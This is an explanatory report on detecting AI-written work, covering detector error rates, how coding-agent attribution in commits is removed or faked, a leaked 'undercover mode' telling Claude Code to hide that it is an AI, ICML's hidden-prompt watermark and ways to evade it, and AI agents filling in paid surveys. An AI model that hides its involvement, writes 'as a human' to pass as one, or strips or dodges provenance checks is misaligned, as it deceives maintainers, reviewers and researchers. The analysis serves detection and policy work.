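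Earlier prizewinners provide a rough check on Pangram. According to *The Atlantic*, Pangram rated all 25 previous Caine winners as fully human. A Pangram researcher told Scroll.in that no Commonwealth winner from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. With five winners a year, that covers about 65 stories. These results are some evidence against Kejera's view that such tools are biased against "non-standard" English. But with only about 90 stories, the false positive rate could still be as high as roughly 3%, and Pangram may have trained on some of these stories.

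Suppose an editor believes that 10% of submitted stories are AI-written, and uses a detector that catches 97% of them. If its false positive rate is 1 in 10,000, a flagged story has a 99.9% chance of being AI-written. If the rate for this kind of story is 3%, the chance is about 78%. The editor can't tell from the flag which rate applies. Both figures also assume the editor knows nothing else about the story, and drafts, notes and an interview can change the probability a lot.

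A flag from a good detector is a sound reason to ask those questions, but it doesn't justify a public accusation or a penalty by itself. The Authors Guild, which represents published writers in the US, warns against accusing a writer based only on a detector. A flag also can't show whether the writer broke a rule, since some rules allow AI editing.

### A novel withdrawn over AI rumours

Nobody has established whether AI was used to write Jerry Falade's debut novel, *Call Me, I'll Hide the Body*. Falade is a Nigerian doctoral student in chemistry in Dallas. Minotaur Books, part of Macmillan, won a 14-way auction for the novel and a second book, in a deal reported at $2.4 million, according to SmarterArticles' *Guilty Until Proven Human* (2026).

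An editor then questioned the prose. Falade denied using AI in a detailed conversation with his agents, who believed him, as Niumata recounts in *The $2.5 Million Question*. After a meeting on 29 July, the agents said his account had changed and withdrew the book. They told publishers by email that they could no longer "authenticate how the manuscript fully evolved", according to Plagiarism Today's *Author Loses $2 Million Book Deal Over AI Allegations* (2026). SmarterArticles stresses that nobody said a machine had written the book.

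Falade told *The Bookseller*, a trade magazine, that "the story, characters, scenes, humour, structure and voice came from me". He also said he had lost deals within six hours of the rumours, without a proper chance to explain how he worked. According to SmarterArticles, he says he has time-stamped drafts, written notes and dated WhatsApp messages.

The novelist and former editor K. J. Charles points out in *The Plagiarism Machine* that this statement isn't the same as the author saying he didn't use generative AI. Most of the items on his list are ideas in Rajendhran and colleagues' sense, which a writer could supply while a model wrote the sentences. But "voice" is closer to prose, and by Niumata's account the author had already denied using AI, and the wording of a press statement is poor evidence of how someone wrote a book.

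Charles also doubts that an agent would give up a share of $2.4 million without trying hard to find out the truth. That is reasonable, but agents have reasons to withdraw a book on doubt alone. US copyright law doesn't protect machine-generated material without sufficient human authorship, so a publisher that can't tell how a manuscript was written may not know what rights it is buying. The public record shows that Falade's agents lost confidence in his account, but not whether AI wrote any of the novel.

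Drafts don't always remove such doubts. In November the agent of another first-time novelist told colleagues that there was "a significant question-mark" over *Wild Horse Country*, although the author had given her eleven drafts and a notebook of plans and said she hadn't used AI. Schmidt, who shared the letter on Substack, asked why Pangram had flagged the book if two other detectors hadn't. Disagreement between detectors doesn't show which one is wrong, since their error rates differ by genre and model.

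The number of drafts is weak evidence either way, because an AI agent can produce a series of them in minutes and a person may keep only the last. Records of work spread over days or weeks, like the ones the Caine Prize examined, are harder to fake, but they exist only if the writer's software saved them before anyone questioned the work.

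## Tracing code to an AI agent

Coding agents usually record their part in a change as they work, so a maintainer can often trace the change by reading that record. If the developer has removed it, the maintainer has only the code and its description, which are much weaker evidence of origin than a few pages of prose.

### Agent accounts, co-author lines and session links

The agents Copilot, Devin and Google's Jules commit code from their own GitHub accounts, and Cursor usually does too. Developers can still remove this record by copying the changed files and committing them again under their own names.

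Copilot's cloud agent leaves the most detailed record because GitHub puts links to session logs in the agent's commits. Most of the other records show only that an agent took part.

Claude Code records its involvement in a commit with a co-author trailer, a line at the end of the commit message. Git treats a trailer as ordinary text and doesn't check it, so anyone can delete one or add one to a commit that no agent touched.

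Users control most of these lines through settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Agent or Human?* that Cursor's users and administrators can turn its trailer off, as users of Claude Code and Codex can. Some developers want less attribution than the default. One Claude Code user, joka-7, asked Anthropic to include the session link only for people who opt in (*Session URL appended to commit messages and PR descriptions by default*).

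A record can also disappear by accident. Many projects "squash" a pull request when they accept it, combining its commits into one, and whoever does this can rewrite the commit message. Some agents sign the pull request but not the individual commits, so their signature may never enter the project's commit history.

A commit trailer that reaches the maintainer is usually good evidence that an agent took part, but for a few weeks in 2026 a popular code editor added false ones.

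### VS Code credits Copilot for other people's work

In March 2026 Microsoft gave its code editor, VS Code, an option to add "Co-authored-by: Copilot" to commits that involved AI-generated code. The option was off by default until 16 April, when Microsoft changed the default to "all", which covers any use of AI, including autocompletion. The change had no release note, according to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot as a Git Co-Author*.

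Developers then found the co-author line in commits Copilot had not contributed to, even when they had turned off VS Code's AI features. VS Code added the line after they had finished writing the message, so they could not see or remove it before committing. One developer discarded Copilot's suggested commit message, wrote a new one, and still found Copilot listed as co-author.

Dmitriy Vasyura, who had approved the change, apologised on Hacker News, a forum for programmers. He said there was no ill intent, and that some customers expect VS Code to mark AI-generated code, as many similar tools do. The fix, planned for version 1.119, turned the option off by default again and corrected the faulty detection. Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports that Vasyura attributed the reversal to the bug, not the backlash, and confirmed that Microsoft had caught the bug in testing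 but shipped the feature anyway.

Accounts differ on the default setting. heise online's *WTF* found that the default in version 1.118 was "chatAndAgent", apparently a narrower option. Both accounts may be right, since the default changed in three consecutive releases, according to Horikawa and colleagues.

A false credit can harm the developer. One user complained that it could look as if they had used an AI tool their employer hadn't approved, which "could cost people their jobs". A false credit also misleads anyone who reads the project's history. For example, the number of commits crediting Copilot could have jumped in April and dropped in May with no change in how much people used it.

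Turning the option off stopped the false credits, but now when Copilot writes a change in VS Code, the commit has no trailer unless the developer has asked for one. An accurate trailer that developers could see before committing would probably have been a better fix, though it wouldn't have satisfied people who never want one.

### Claude Code's undercover mode

On 31 March 2026, Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code. One file, publicly available in *source dump of claude code*, describes an "undercover mode" for Anthropic staff. When they use Claude Code on a public project, the mode removes all attribution and gives the model instructions on what to leave out of commit messages and pull requests.

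According to the file, the purpose is to prevent leaks of internal model codenames, project names and other company information. The instructions therefore forbid codenames, unreleased version numbers and the names of Slack channels. They also forbid co-author lines and "any mention that you are an AI", and tell the model to write commit messages "as a human developer would". The mode is on unless Claude Code has confirmed that the project is on a list of internal projects, and staff cannot force it off. It does nothing in the version customers use.

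The free-software developer joeyh said that Anthropic was making tools that "explicitly lie about the origin of patches". He argued that any project that requires a Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify their right to submit code, should ban the company's employees and contractors. On Hacker News, the user mzajc disputed comments that the mode hides only internal information by quoting the prompt's ban on mentioning AI. Another user there saw little to worry about, arguing that anyone can already turn off Claude Code's co-author line and that the rest of the prompt is clearly about internal use.

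In a statement quoted in Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic called the leak a packaging problem caused by human error and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. The statement doesn't address undercover mode.

The stated purpose justifies only part of the mode. Claude Code's usual co-author line names the model, so it would reveal the existence of any unreleased model an employee was testing. But a line that said only "Claude" would have avoided this, and using AI isn't itself a company secret. Whether the mode led to provenance laundering depends on facts missing from the file, such as how often staff used it on other people's projects, what those projects' rules were, and whether the maintainers assumed that Anthropic's employees use Claude anyway.

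The instruction to write like a human developer may do more to hide the agent's involvement than the missing trailer does, because long, careful messages are the main sign of an agent's work.

### Telling one agent from another

In a January 2026 fingerprinting study, Ghaleb trained a program to identify which of five agents had made a pull request. The study used 33,580 agent pull requests from AIDev and 41 measurements of each, such as description length and how evenly changes were spread across files. The program's F1 score was 97.2%. F1 combines precision (P) with recall (R), the share of relevant items that a program finds. It equals 2PR/(P + R), so it is high only when P and R are both high.

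The study concludes that its method can detect agent-written code that people submit, but it didn't test this. It included no human pull requests, so the program only had to identify which agent wrote each one and never had to tell agents' code from people's.

The study also doesn't mention removing attribution lines first. These lines can affect the result even if the program never reads the names in them, because they make a one-line commit message longer. The share of commit messages with several lines was the most important measurement in the study. In *AgenTag*, published in August, Ghaleb found that removing attribution lines cut this share from 84% to 28% for Devin and from 55% to 2% for Copilot. Some of what looked like writing style in the January study was therefore probably the agents' attribution lines.

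### Telling agents from people

AgenTag is a better test of whether unsigned work is recognisable. Ghaleb first removed the trailers, links to the agents' websites and standard template text, then deleted any remaining mentions of the agents' names. A model then had to distinguish agents' pull requests from people's in a set with equal numbers of each.

| Evidence the model could use | F1 |
|---|---|
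| Title, description, commit messages, code measurements and timing | 0.89 |
| Title and description only | 0.85 |
| Code only | 0.65 |

The human and agent pull requests came from partly different projects, so the model might have learned to recognise projects instead of authors. To check, Ghaleb used only projects that contained both kinds of pull request, and tested the model on projects it hadn't seen in training. Its F1 score using titles and descriptions fell from 0.85 to 0.81, so the model wasn't just recognising projects.

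The signatures mattered more for some agents than for others. When a model had to name the agent from its text, removing every marker lowered F1 from 0.985 to 0.971 for Copilot and from 0.717 to 0.446 for Claude Code. AIDev uses the trailer to identify Claude Code's pull requests, so a model that can read the trailer is partly given the correct label.

An October 2026 study by Horikawa and colleagues covers 7.8 million individual commits from 1,226 established GitHub projects. About 2.8 million date from June 2025 to August 2026, and the rest are human commits from two earlier periods. The researchers used agent accounts and Claude Code's trailer to label about 170,000 commits as agents' work. They then hid these signatures and tested several detectors on projects that the detectors hadn't seen in training.

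The best detector scores each commit by the words in its message and code, giving more weight to rarer words. Agents made 5.9% of the commits in the test. The detector found about half of these, but its precision was 0.332, so about two-thirds of the commits it flagged were labeled as human-made.

### Why an F1 of 0.89 is compatible with a precision of 0.332

Most of the apparent conflict comes from the base rate. An F1 of 0.89 on balanced data is what a detector would get if it caught 89% of agents' work and wrongly flagged 11% of people's. If agents made only 5.9% of the pull requests, its precision would be

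0.89 × 0.059 / (0.89 × 0.059 + 0.11 × 0.941) ≈ 0.34

which is almost the same as the commit detector's. The calculation also works in reverse. The commit detector's results imply that it wrongly flagged about 6.3% of human commits, and with equal numbers of agent and human commits, its precision would have been about 89%.

| Detector | Agents' work caught | Human work flagged | Precision if half is agents' | Precision if 5.9% is agents' |
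|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTag, assuming equal error rates | 89% | 11% | 89% | 34% |
| Best commit detector | 50% | 6.3% | 89% | 33% |

In a project with 1,000 commits, 59 of them by agents, the commit detector would flag about 29 agent commits and 59 human ones. AgenTag catches more agent work, probably because a pull request contains more text than a commit. Neither detector is nearly accurate enough for a maintainer to treat a flag as proof.

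Weighted F1 hides this problem because it averages the scores for agent and human work in proportion to how common each is. The commit detector's weighted F1 was 0.919, but a program that labelled every commit as human would score about 0.91.

A stricter threshold doesn't help much either. Horikawa and colleagues also built a detector from 32 measurements, such as the length of the message and the share of changed lines that were additions. Of the 1% of commits it ranked as most suspicious, 31.6% were agents' work. A maintainer who reviewed all of these would find about one in twenty of all the agents' commits.

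General-purpose models didn't solve the problem. Given 16 labelled examples, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol would be right about only 14.3% of the commits it attributed to agents if agent commits were as common as they are in practice. In Desai and colleagues' tests, the best general models almost never mistook human prose for AI prose, but most commits contain very little prose.

### Why messages reveal more than code

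Horikawa and colleagues used AUC to measure how well detectors distinguish agent commits from human ones using the commit message, the code, or both. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen agent commit a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing would give 0.5. The best detector's AUC was 0.716 with the code alone and 0.859 with the message alone, and adding the code to the message left it at 0.859.

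Much of the difference is in length. Claude Code's typical commit message has 73 words, while people's messages in the same projects have 10. A detector that used only the number of words in the message and the numbers of lines and files changed had an AUC of 0.789. The detector that used 32 measurements was barely better, at 0.792.

Horikawa and colleagues then compared agent and human commits of roughly equal size from the same project, month and programming language. For Claude Code, the AUC of the 32-measurement detector fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The word-based detector did little better, at 0.600, and scored 0.533 with only the code. On Copilot, the word-based detector kept more of its accuracy, scoring 0.737 with the message and code together, but only 0.545 with the code alone.

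Code style identifies human programmers, as Ghaleb points out, so it is surprising that it reveals so little about agents. He suggests that developers have optimised agents to write conventional code. Agents also tend to match the style of the files around them, and a project's formatting tools may remove the remaining differences. Code leaves its writer few choices, which is also why watermarks work badly in it, but a commit message can be almost any length and include as much explanation as its writer wants.

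A developer can hide most of the evidence of an agent's work by asking for one-line commit messages. Ghaleb notes that a standing instruction in a project file could make an agent write in a plain, human-like style. The examples of good messages in Anthropic's undercover instructions are all single lines, such as "Add support for custom key bindings".

Relying on length also penalises careful people. A contributor who explains each change in 70 words will look more like Claude Code than one who has Claude Code make the change and then types "fix bug".

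### New agents and changing habits

A detector in real use will have to classify commits from agents it wasn't trained on. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues removed one agent at a time from the training data, along with every project it appeared in. The word-based detector's AUC on Claude Code then fell to 0.524, so it had mostly learned the vocabulary of the agents in its training data. The 32-measurement detector reached 0.702, but with a threshold chosen on other agents, it caught only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits.

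Agents that a detector was trained on also change over time. When the researchers trained the 32-measurement detector on data from June 2025 and did not retrain it, its AUC on Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. The share of Copilot messages containing the line "Initial plan" also fell, from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, and later recovered. The detector may have been responding partly to Copilot's templates, and recognising those doesn't show how well it would recognise Copilot's work once a developer had rewritten the message.

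For Claude Code, the same detector's precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320, although it hadn't improved at ranking commits. Claude Code's share of the test commits had grown from 0.3% to 10.8%, so a flag was more likely to be right. A maintainer who looked only at precision would think the detector had become more than ten times better, but it never found more than 9.1% of Claude Code's commits in any month.

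### Agent work labelled as human

All of these figures depend on the labels, and in these datasets "human" means only that nobody found a sign of an agent. AIDev labels each pull request by the account that submitted it. Horikawa and colleagues also look for signatures and exclude known bots, but an agent's commits would still count as human if the developer had turned attribution off. They left out OpenAI's Codex because their rules couldn't identify its commits, so any Codex commit without another recognised sign would count as human too. Codex made 65% of the agent pull requests that Ghaleb took from AIDev.

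Sometimes nobody can settle whether code should be labeled as human or AI-written. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer closed it as likely AI-generated, and over 240 people endorsed the maintainer's comment. The contributor said they had used AI tools only for autocompletion. The commits carried no agent signature, so a dataset would label them as human.

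Ghaleb tried to estimate how much agent work the human label hides in AIDev. Besides the 5.0% of "human" pull requests with explicit signs of AI, AgenTag gave 10.5% of them a better than even chance of being an agent's. It couldn't see the explicit signs, yet they were much more common among the pull requests that it found most suspicious:

| AgenTag's probability that an agent wrote it | "Human" pull requests with explicit signs of AI |
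|---|---|
| Any | 5.0% |
| Above 0.5 | 18.8% |
| Above 0.7 | 26.0% |
| Above 0.9 | 39.1% |

This suggests that AgenTag found real agent work among the supposedly human pull requests. The VS Code bug can't explain the signs, because Ghaleb's data comes from a 2025 version of AIDev. Ghaleb treats 10.5% as an upper bound, since some flags will be false. But AgenTag also misses agent work, and it was trained on the same faulty labels, so the true share could be higher than 10.5%.

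The errors also make it hard to know how good the detectors are. In the example of 1,000 commits, 59 of the 88 flagged commits had a human label. If 12 of those were really unsigned agent work, the detector would have been right about 41 of its 88 flags, for a precision of 47% instead of 33%. Unsigned agent work that it failed to flag would lower its recall. Horikawa and colleagues say they don't know whether the errors make the results look better or worse overall.

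All the detectors learned from agents' work that originally carried some sign of its origin. Testing them with that sign hidden may not show how well they find work that someone chose not to sign, because people who turn attribution off may edit the code more, write their own messages, or use agents for different tasks.

Research that compares agents with people has the same problem. Suppose that 20% of agents' changes and 10% of people's later need a bug fix. If a quarter of the changes labelled as human are unsigned agent work of the same quality, the measured human rate will be 12.5%, and the gap will shrink from 10 percentage points to 7.5. But if developers mostly remove the signature from agent work they have checked carefully, the remaining signed work will make agents look worse than they are.

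A pull request labeled as an agent's work may also include code that a person wrote. Horikawa and colleagues cite a study in which 45.1% of the Claude Code pull requests that projects accepted went through further changes, including bug fixes.

Researchers comparing agents' commits with humans' could keep unsigned agent work out of the human sample by using commits from before coding agents existed, as Ghaleb suggested in January. But Horikawa and colleagues found that between the period before AI assistants and the period with agents, the median human commit message grew from 7 words to 9 and the median change from 16 lines to 21. Researchers who used old commits would wrongly attribute some of this general shift to agents, while those who used recent ones would count unsigned agent work as human. Horikawa and colleagues prefer recent commits and advise researchers to treat the number of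 signed agent commits as a minimum.

They also recommend that agents record attribution when they make the commit, in signed data that survives editing and squashing. This would help keep developers from losing the record by accident, but anyone could still copy the code into a new commit. They suggest that maintainers require disclosure and automatically check every change for it. This can catch contributors who forget to say whether they used AI, but not those who lie.

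## AI-written peer reviews and survey answers

Conference organizers want a reviewer's own opinion of a paper, and survey researchers want a respondent's own opinion. A maintainer can use an agent's bug fix if it works, but a model's survey answer is useless as a record of what a person thinks, however sensible it is.

The recipient of an AI-written review or survey answer could have asked a model directly. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed people who had reviewed for ICML 2026, a large machine learning conference, or overseen its reviewing, and found that 54% supported trying clearly labelled AI reviews alongside human ones. Many of them would therefore accept an AI review as an addition, but not as a secret replacement for a human one.

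When reviewers secretly submit AI-written reviews, their opinions also look more independent than they are. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that AI reviewers lack the diversity of perspectives in human peer review. If two of a paper's three reviewers submit reviews written by similar models, the conference organizers unknowingly get fewer than three independent opinions.

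### Two policies at ICML 2026

ICML banned reviewers from using AI in 2025. For 2026 the organisers surveyed past reviewers and found them split, with about 40% strongly preferring a ban and about 30% strongly preferring permission, according to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*. Only 74 people answered that survey, but the organisers decided that any single rule would alienate a lot of reviewers. They adopted two:

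- The conservative policy banned AI at every stage, except for inadvertent use in tools such as search engines and grammar checkers.
- The permissive policy let reviewers use AI to understand the paper and related work and to polish their own text. They couldn't ask it for the paper's strengths and weaknesses, an outline of the review or the review itself.

Authors could require the conservative policy for their paper, but any of them who also reviewed had to be willing to follow it. Reviewers also stated a preference, and those who strongly preferred the permissive policy did not have to follow the conservative one.

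### The hidden instruction

To enforce the conservative policy, ICML put an instruction in each manuscript's PDF that a model would read but a person wouldn't see. The instruction was to include two phrases in the review, which the organisers had drawn at random for each paper from a dictionary of 170,000 phrases. If a reviewer uploaded the paper to a chatbot and pasted the answer into the review form, the review would probably contain both phrases.

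The method comes from *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), which calls the phrases a watermark. Unlike the watermarks that Google and Anthropic use, these phrases require no secret key or cooperation from an AI company, because the conference controls the document that the reviewer gives to the model.

The random choice protects honest reviewers. A reviewer who doesn't use AI can't know which phrases ICML drew, so their review can match only by luck. Suppose a person's review happens to contain eight of the dictionary's phrases. These make 28 pairs out of about 14.4 billion possible, so the chance that one of them is the pair hidden in that paper is about 1 in 500 million. If all of the roughly 53,000 reviews under the conservative policy were like this, the chance of even one false match would be about 1 in 10,000.

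*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML's own calculation also gave 1 in 10,000. This is much stricter than a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 per review, which would mean about five false accusations in 53,000 human reviews. If ICML had used one phrase instead of two, the same reviewer would have had an 8 in 170,000 chance of a match, and ICML could have expected two or three false matches.

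The calculation makes no assumption about style, so a reviewer who writes like a chatbot is no more likely than anyone else to be falsely accused. Rao, Kumar and colleagues point out that a test based on typical AI wording can have a low average error rate and still accuse the same person repeatedly. In *Evaluation of a Method to Detect Peer Reviews*, they report that versions of their method produced no false positives on 28,028 human reviews from 2021 and 10,022 from 2024.

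The guarantee covers only coincidental matches. A review might also match because the reviewer noticed the instruction and quoted it in a complaint, so a person at ICML checked every match before the conference acted on it.

### What ICML found

ICML found both phrases in 795 reviews by 506 reviewers under the conservative policy, and it deleted those reviews. Of the 506 reviewers, 51 had used AI in more than half of their reviews. ICML removed these 51 from the reviewer pool and deleted all of their reviews.

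Reciprocal reviewers, the authors nominated to review for the conference as a condition of submitting a paper, received the heaviest penalty. ICML rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because 398 reciprocal reviewers had broken the policy. The announcement at first attributed the 497 rejections to all 506 reviewers, and Agarwal and colleagues corrected it on 26 March. The other 108 weren't reciprocal reviewers for any paper still under consideration. The penalty also affected co-authors, who may not have known how their colleague was reviewing.

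Agarwal and colleagues say they did not judge the quality of the reviews or the reviewers' intentions. A match shows that the review contains text from a model that had been given the paper. The reviewer may have read the paper closely and asked for help with two paragraphs, or may never have opened it.

### What the hidden phrases miss

Agarwal and colleagues describe the method as easy to get around, especially since people knew about it for almost the whole review period. A reviewer can delete the instruction, remove the phrases, or type a summary of the paper into the chatbot instead of uploading it. Models can also ignore the instruction, though in tests shortly before the submission deadline, most followed it more than 80% of the time. Having a second model paraphrase the review may not help much. In Rao and colleagues' experiments with older models, over 94% of marked reviews kept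 their phrase after paraphrasing.

In an anonymous survey by Kim and colleagues, 165 of 732 reviewers under the conservative policy (22.5%) admitted using AI. The survey excluded the 506 reviewers ICML had already caught, who were fewer than 5% of those under that policy. If the people who answered were typical, ICML's method caught about one in six of the reviewers who used AI.

The hidden phrases appeared in 1.5% of reviews under the conservative policy and 2.9% under the permissive one, where 91.5% of reviewers reported using AI. Across both policies, the most common uses were polishing text and understanding the paper, neither of which necessarily puts those phrases into a review. The method therefore misses much of the AI use, but it mainly detects pasted output from a model that has read the paper, which is the case where the conference is most likely to have lost the reviewer's own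 judgement.

Some reviewers under the permissive policy also broke their rules. Of 425, 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly banned, such as brainstorming criticisms or drafting part of the review. They often blamed their workload or said they weren't sure what was allowed. One reviewer admitted to having sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", an influence that no test of the review's wording could detect.

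### Whether the policy changed the outcome

Kim and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on papers whose authors accepted either policy, moving 1,686 to the conservative policy and leaving 15,191 under the permissive one. ICML accepted 27.0% of the first group and 26.5% of the second. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of a group of papers, rated them very slightly higher.

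The experiment compared two policies, and reviewers used AI under both, so it does not show that AI reviews give the same scores as human ones. Pangram classified about 59% of sampled reviews in the first group as human-written and 37% in the second. Because the groups differed by only about 22 percentage points, any effect of AI on a review's score would appear about a fifth of its real size in a comparison between them. The published figures are compatible with AI involvement raising a score by about a quarter of a point.

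### Objections to hidden prompts

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, also hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers in 2026, and some reviewers objected publicly. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, who called the practice "a trap that presumes bad faith" and argued that it damages the trust reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called it a "poor mechanism" that puts too much blame on reviewers and doesn't address the larger problems of peer review.

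Auer also reported that he initially rejected a paper because of the instructions. He sometimes converts PDFs to Word documents, which made some of the instructions visible, and he assumed that the authors had planted the first one he saw. This was a reasonable mistake, because some authors do hide instructions asking a model for a favourable review, and ICLR treats that as attempted collusion. He reversed his decision after finding instructions in a second paper and reading a discussion on Reddit, but other reviewers may not have discovered that the authors weren't responsible.

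The NeurIPS committee said it couldn't discuss the prompts in detail without making them less effective. It also said it was telling reviewers who noticed the prompts not to penalise the papers. Nihar Shah, who led ICML's effort and shared the method with NeurIPS, told The Transmitter that researchers had shown "overwhelming support" because they were tired of pasted AI reviews.

Both sides have reasonable arguments, and the harm to trust is hard to measure. The risk to authors seems easier to fix, since a conference can warn every reviewer in advance that it may have altered the PDFs. ICML's method was public for most of its review period, and ICML still caught hundreds of people with it.

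The choice of phrases matters more than one would expect from the argument about trust. NeurIPS's phrases included "This work addresses the central challenge" and "The claims of the paper", and Atito found the same prompt in all four papers she reviewed. If NeurIPS used the same few phrases throughout, ICML's guarantee doesn't apply. The false positive rate would then depend on how often people write those phrases unprompted, and a person could easily write "the claims of the paper".

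### ICLR 2026's rules

ICLR 2026 let reviewers use AI if they disclosed it, and held them responsible for everything in the review. It also warned that giving a chatbot an unpublished paper could breach confidentiality. Penalties could include rejecting all of the reviewer's own submissions. In November 2025, after many complaints, ICLR repeated that threat for very poor reviews containing false claims or invented references.

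The organisers took milder action. They ran two detectors on more than 75,000 reviews and told area chairs which ones both detectors had classified as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs treated this as one possible sign of a bad review, much like extreme shortness. In its retrospective, ICLR (2026) announced that it would remove from its reviewer pool anyone who had repeatedly written low-quality reviews, but it listed no papers rejected because of their authors' reviewing.

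ICLR explained that detectors are far from perfect and that it didn't want to punish people whose judgements were sound and who had used AI only to help with the writing. This protects reviewers who had AI fix their English, but it also means that someone who pastes in a competent AI review will probably face no consequences, even though the authors and the area chair will mistake the AI's judgement for the reviewer's. ICML punished reviewers who did this and dealt with bad human reviews under its other rules.

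### How many reviews are AI-written

The best-known estimate of AI-written peer reviews is for ICLR 2026. It comes from *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025), written after Graham Neubig offered a bounty on Twitter for an analysis of the conference's papers and reviews. Emi used EditLens, a Pangram classifier that sorts text into five levels from fully human to fully AI-generated. It classified 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and detected some AI involvement in more than half.

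Emi works for Pangram, but he checked the analysis by running EditLens on ICLR's reviews from 2022. It classified none of the fully human ones as fully AI-generated. The 21% is therefore unlikely to consist of false alarms, though some of those reviewers may have given a model detailed notes to write up.

Other researchers have used different methods, and their results measure different things:

| Reviews | Method | Result |
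|---|---|---|
| Several computer science conferences, in an earlier study | Statistical estimate for whole groups of reviews | AI substantially modified 6.5–16.9% of the text |
| ICLR 2026 | EditLens on every review | 21% fully AI-generated |
| ICML 2026, permissive policy | Pangram on a sample | 63% AI-generated or mixed |
| ICML 2026, conservative policy | Pangram on a sample | 48% AI-generated or mixed |
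| ICML 2026, conservative policy | Anonymous survey | 22.5% of reviewers used AI |
| ICML 2026, conservative policy | Hidden phrases | 1.5% of reviews |

The last three rows describe the same policy at the same conference. People may have underreported their AI use, and those who broke the rule may have been less willing to answer. Some of the 48% may also have followed the rule, because the conservative policy tolerated grammar checkers, many of which now use language models. A review could therefore be classified as "mixed" even if the reviewer never used a chatbot. The true share of reviews that broke the policy is probably well above 1.5%, but nobody knows whether it is closer to 20% or 40%.

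Emi also found that reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores, and concluded that reviewers were leaving the judgement to AI as well as the writing. This is plausible, since chatbots tend to be agreeable. But reviewers who put in less effort might use AI more and also score more generously, and Emi's comparison can't separate the two explanations. ICML's experiment avoids that problem, but its two groups were too similar in their use of AI to settle the question.

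### Paid survey respondents

Paid survey respondents have more reason than reviewers to use AI. They usually get a fixed fee, gain nothing from the study's findings and never meet the researcher.

The problem began soon after ChatGPT's release. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues used a classifier and keystroke records to estimate that 33–46% of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, used a language model when asked to summarise text. People may be more tempted to use a model for summaries than for their own opinions, so this estimate is weak evidence about surveys.

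*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) reports on a realistic survey about drones and privacy, run in July and August 2025 with 250 Americans recruited from Mechanical Turk and from Prolific, a platform aimed at academic researchers. The survey's web page recorded what people copied and pasted. Xu and Malkin suspected AI use if someone admitted it, pasted something for every open-ended question, or both copied at least ten words of the survey and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere.

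| Platform | Version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prolific | 5 minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific | 10 minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific | 5 minutes, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes | 49 | 83.7% |
| Mechanical Turk | 5 minutes, copy and paste disabled | 51 | At least 27.5% |

The difference between the platforms is far too large to be due to chance. Within Prolific, the counts were four people, one and none, and these differences are too small to show that asking people to avoid AI works. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants in the ordinary survey also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

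Disabling copy and paste seems to have reduced AI use, but 29% of the answers in that group were useless, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Xu and Malkin had no pasting records for this group, so they had to estimate its AI use by reading the answers.

### Which checks work

Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to tick "disagree", to catch people who aren't reading. *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control* (2026) points out that they designed these checks for inattentive people and simple bots. An AI model, by contrast, reads every question. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) built an AI agent to answer surveys as a plausible person would, and it passed 99.8% of standard attention checks.

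Speed is also a poor sign of AI use. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed researchers who collect written answers from paid online workers. Of those who had noticed AI use, 64% cited unusually fast completion as a clue. But Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, with a median of about ten minutes compared with six, though the difference wasn't statistically significant.

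Odd open-ended questions were better at revealing likely AI use. When Xu and Malkin asked whom people would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users chose a scientist, including six who chose Alan Turing, compared with only one of the other 153 participants. Asked the shape of a red ball, suspected AI users mostly answered "sphere" or "spherical", while others mostly answered "round" or "circle". These clues will probably stop working once people tell the model to answer briefly and casually.

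All five suspected users on Prolific denied using AI when asked, but asking worked surprisingly well on agents. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin told three commercial browser agents to fill in the survey. Google's Gemini refused all 90 times. Claude completed 35 of 90 attempts and correctly named itself in 33, while Perplexity's agent completed 28 and identified itself as AI in 27. When told that only real people should answer, Claude refused every time. Telling the agents to avoid detection made them less likely to finish.

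Researchers shouldn't rely on this honesty. Xu and Malkin used short, simple prompts, the companies have since released new models, and someone can build an agent that lies, as Westwood did. Claude's agent also filled in the form without triggering any copy, paste or keyboard events, so the only sign of it in the records that exposed human users would have been a suspicious absence of typing.

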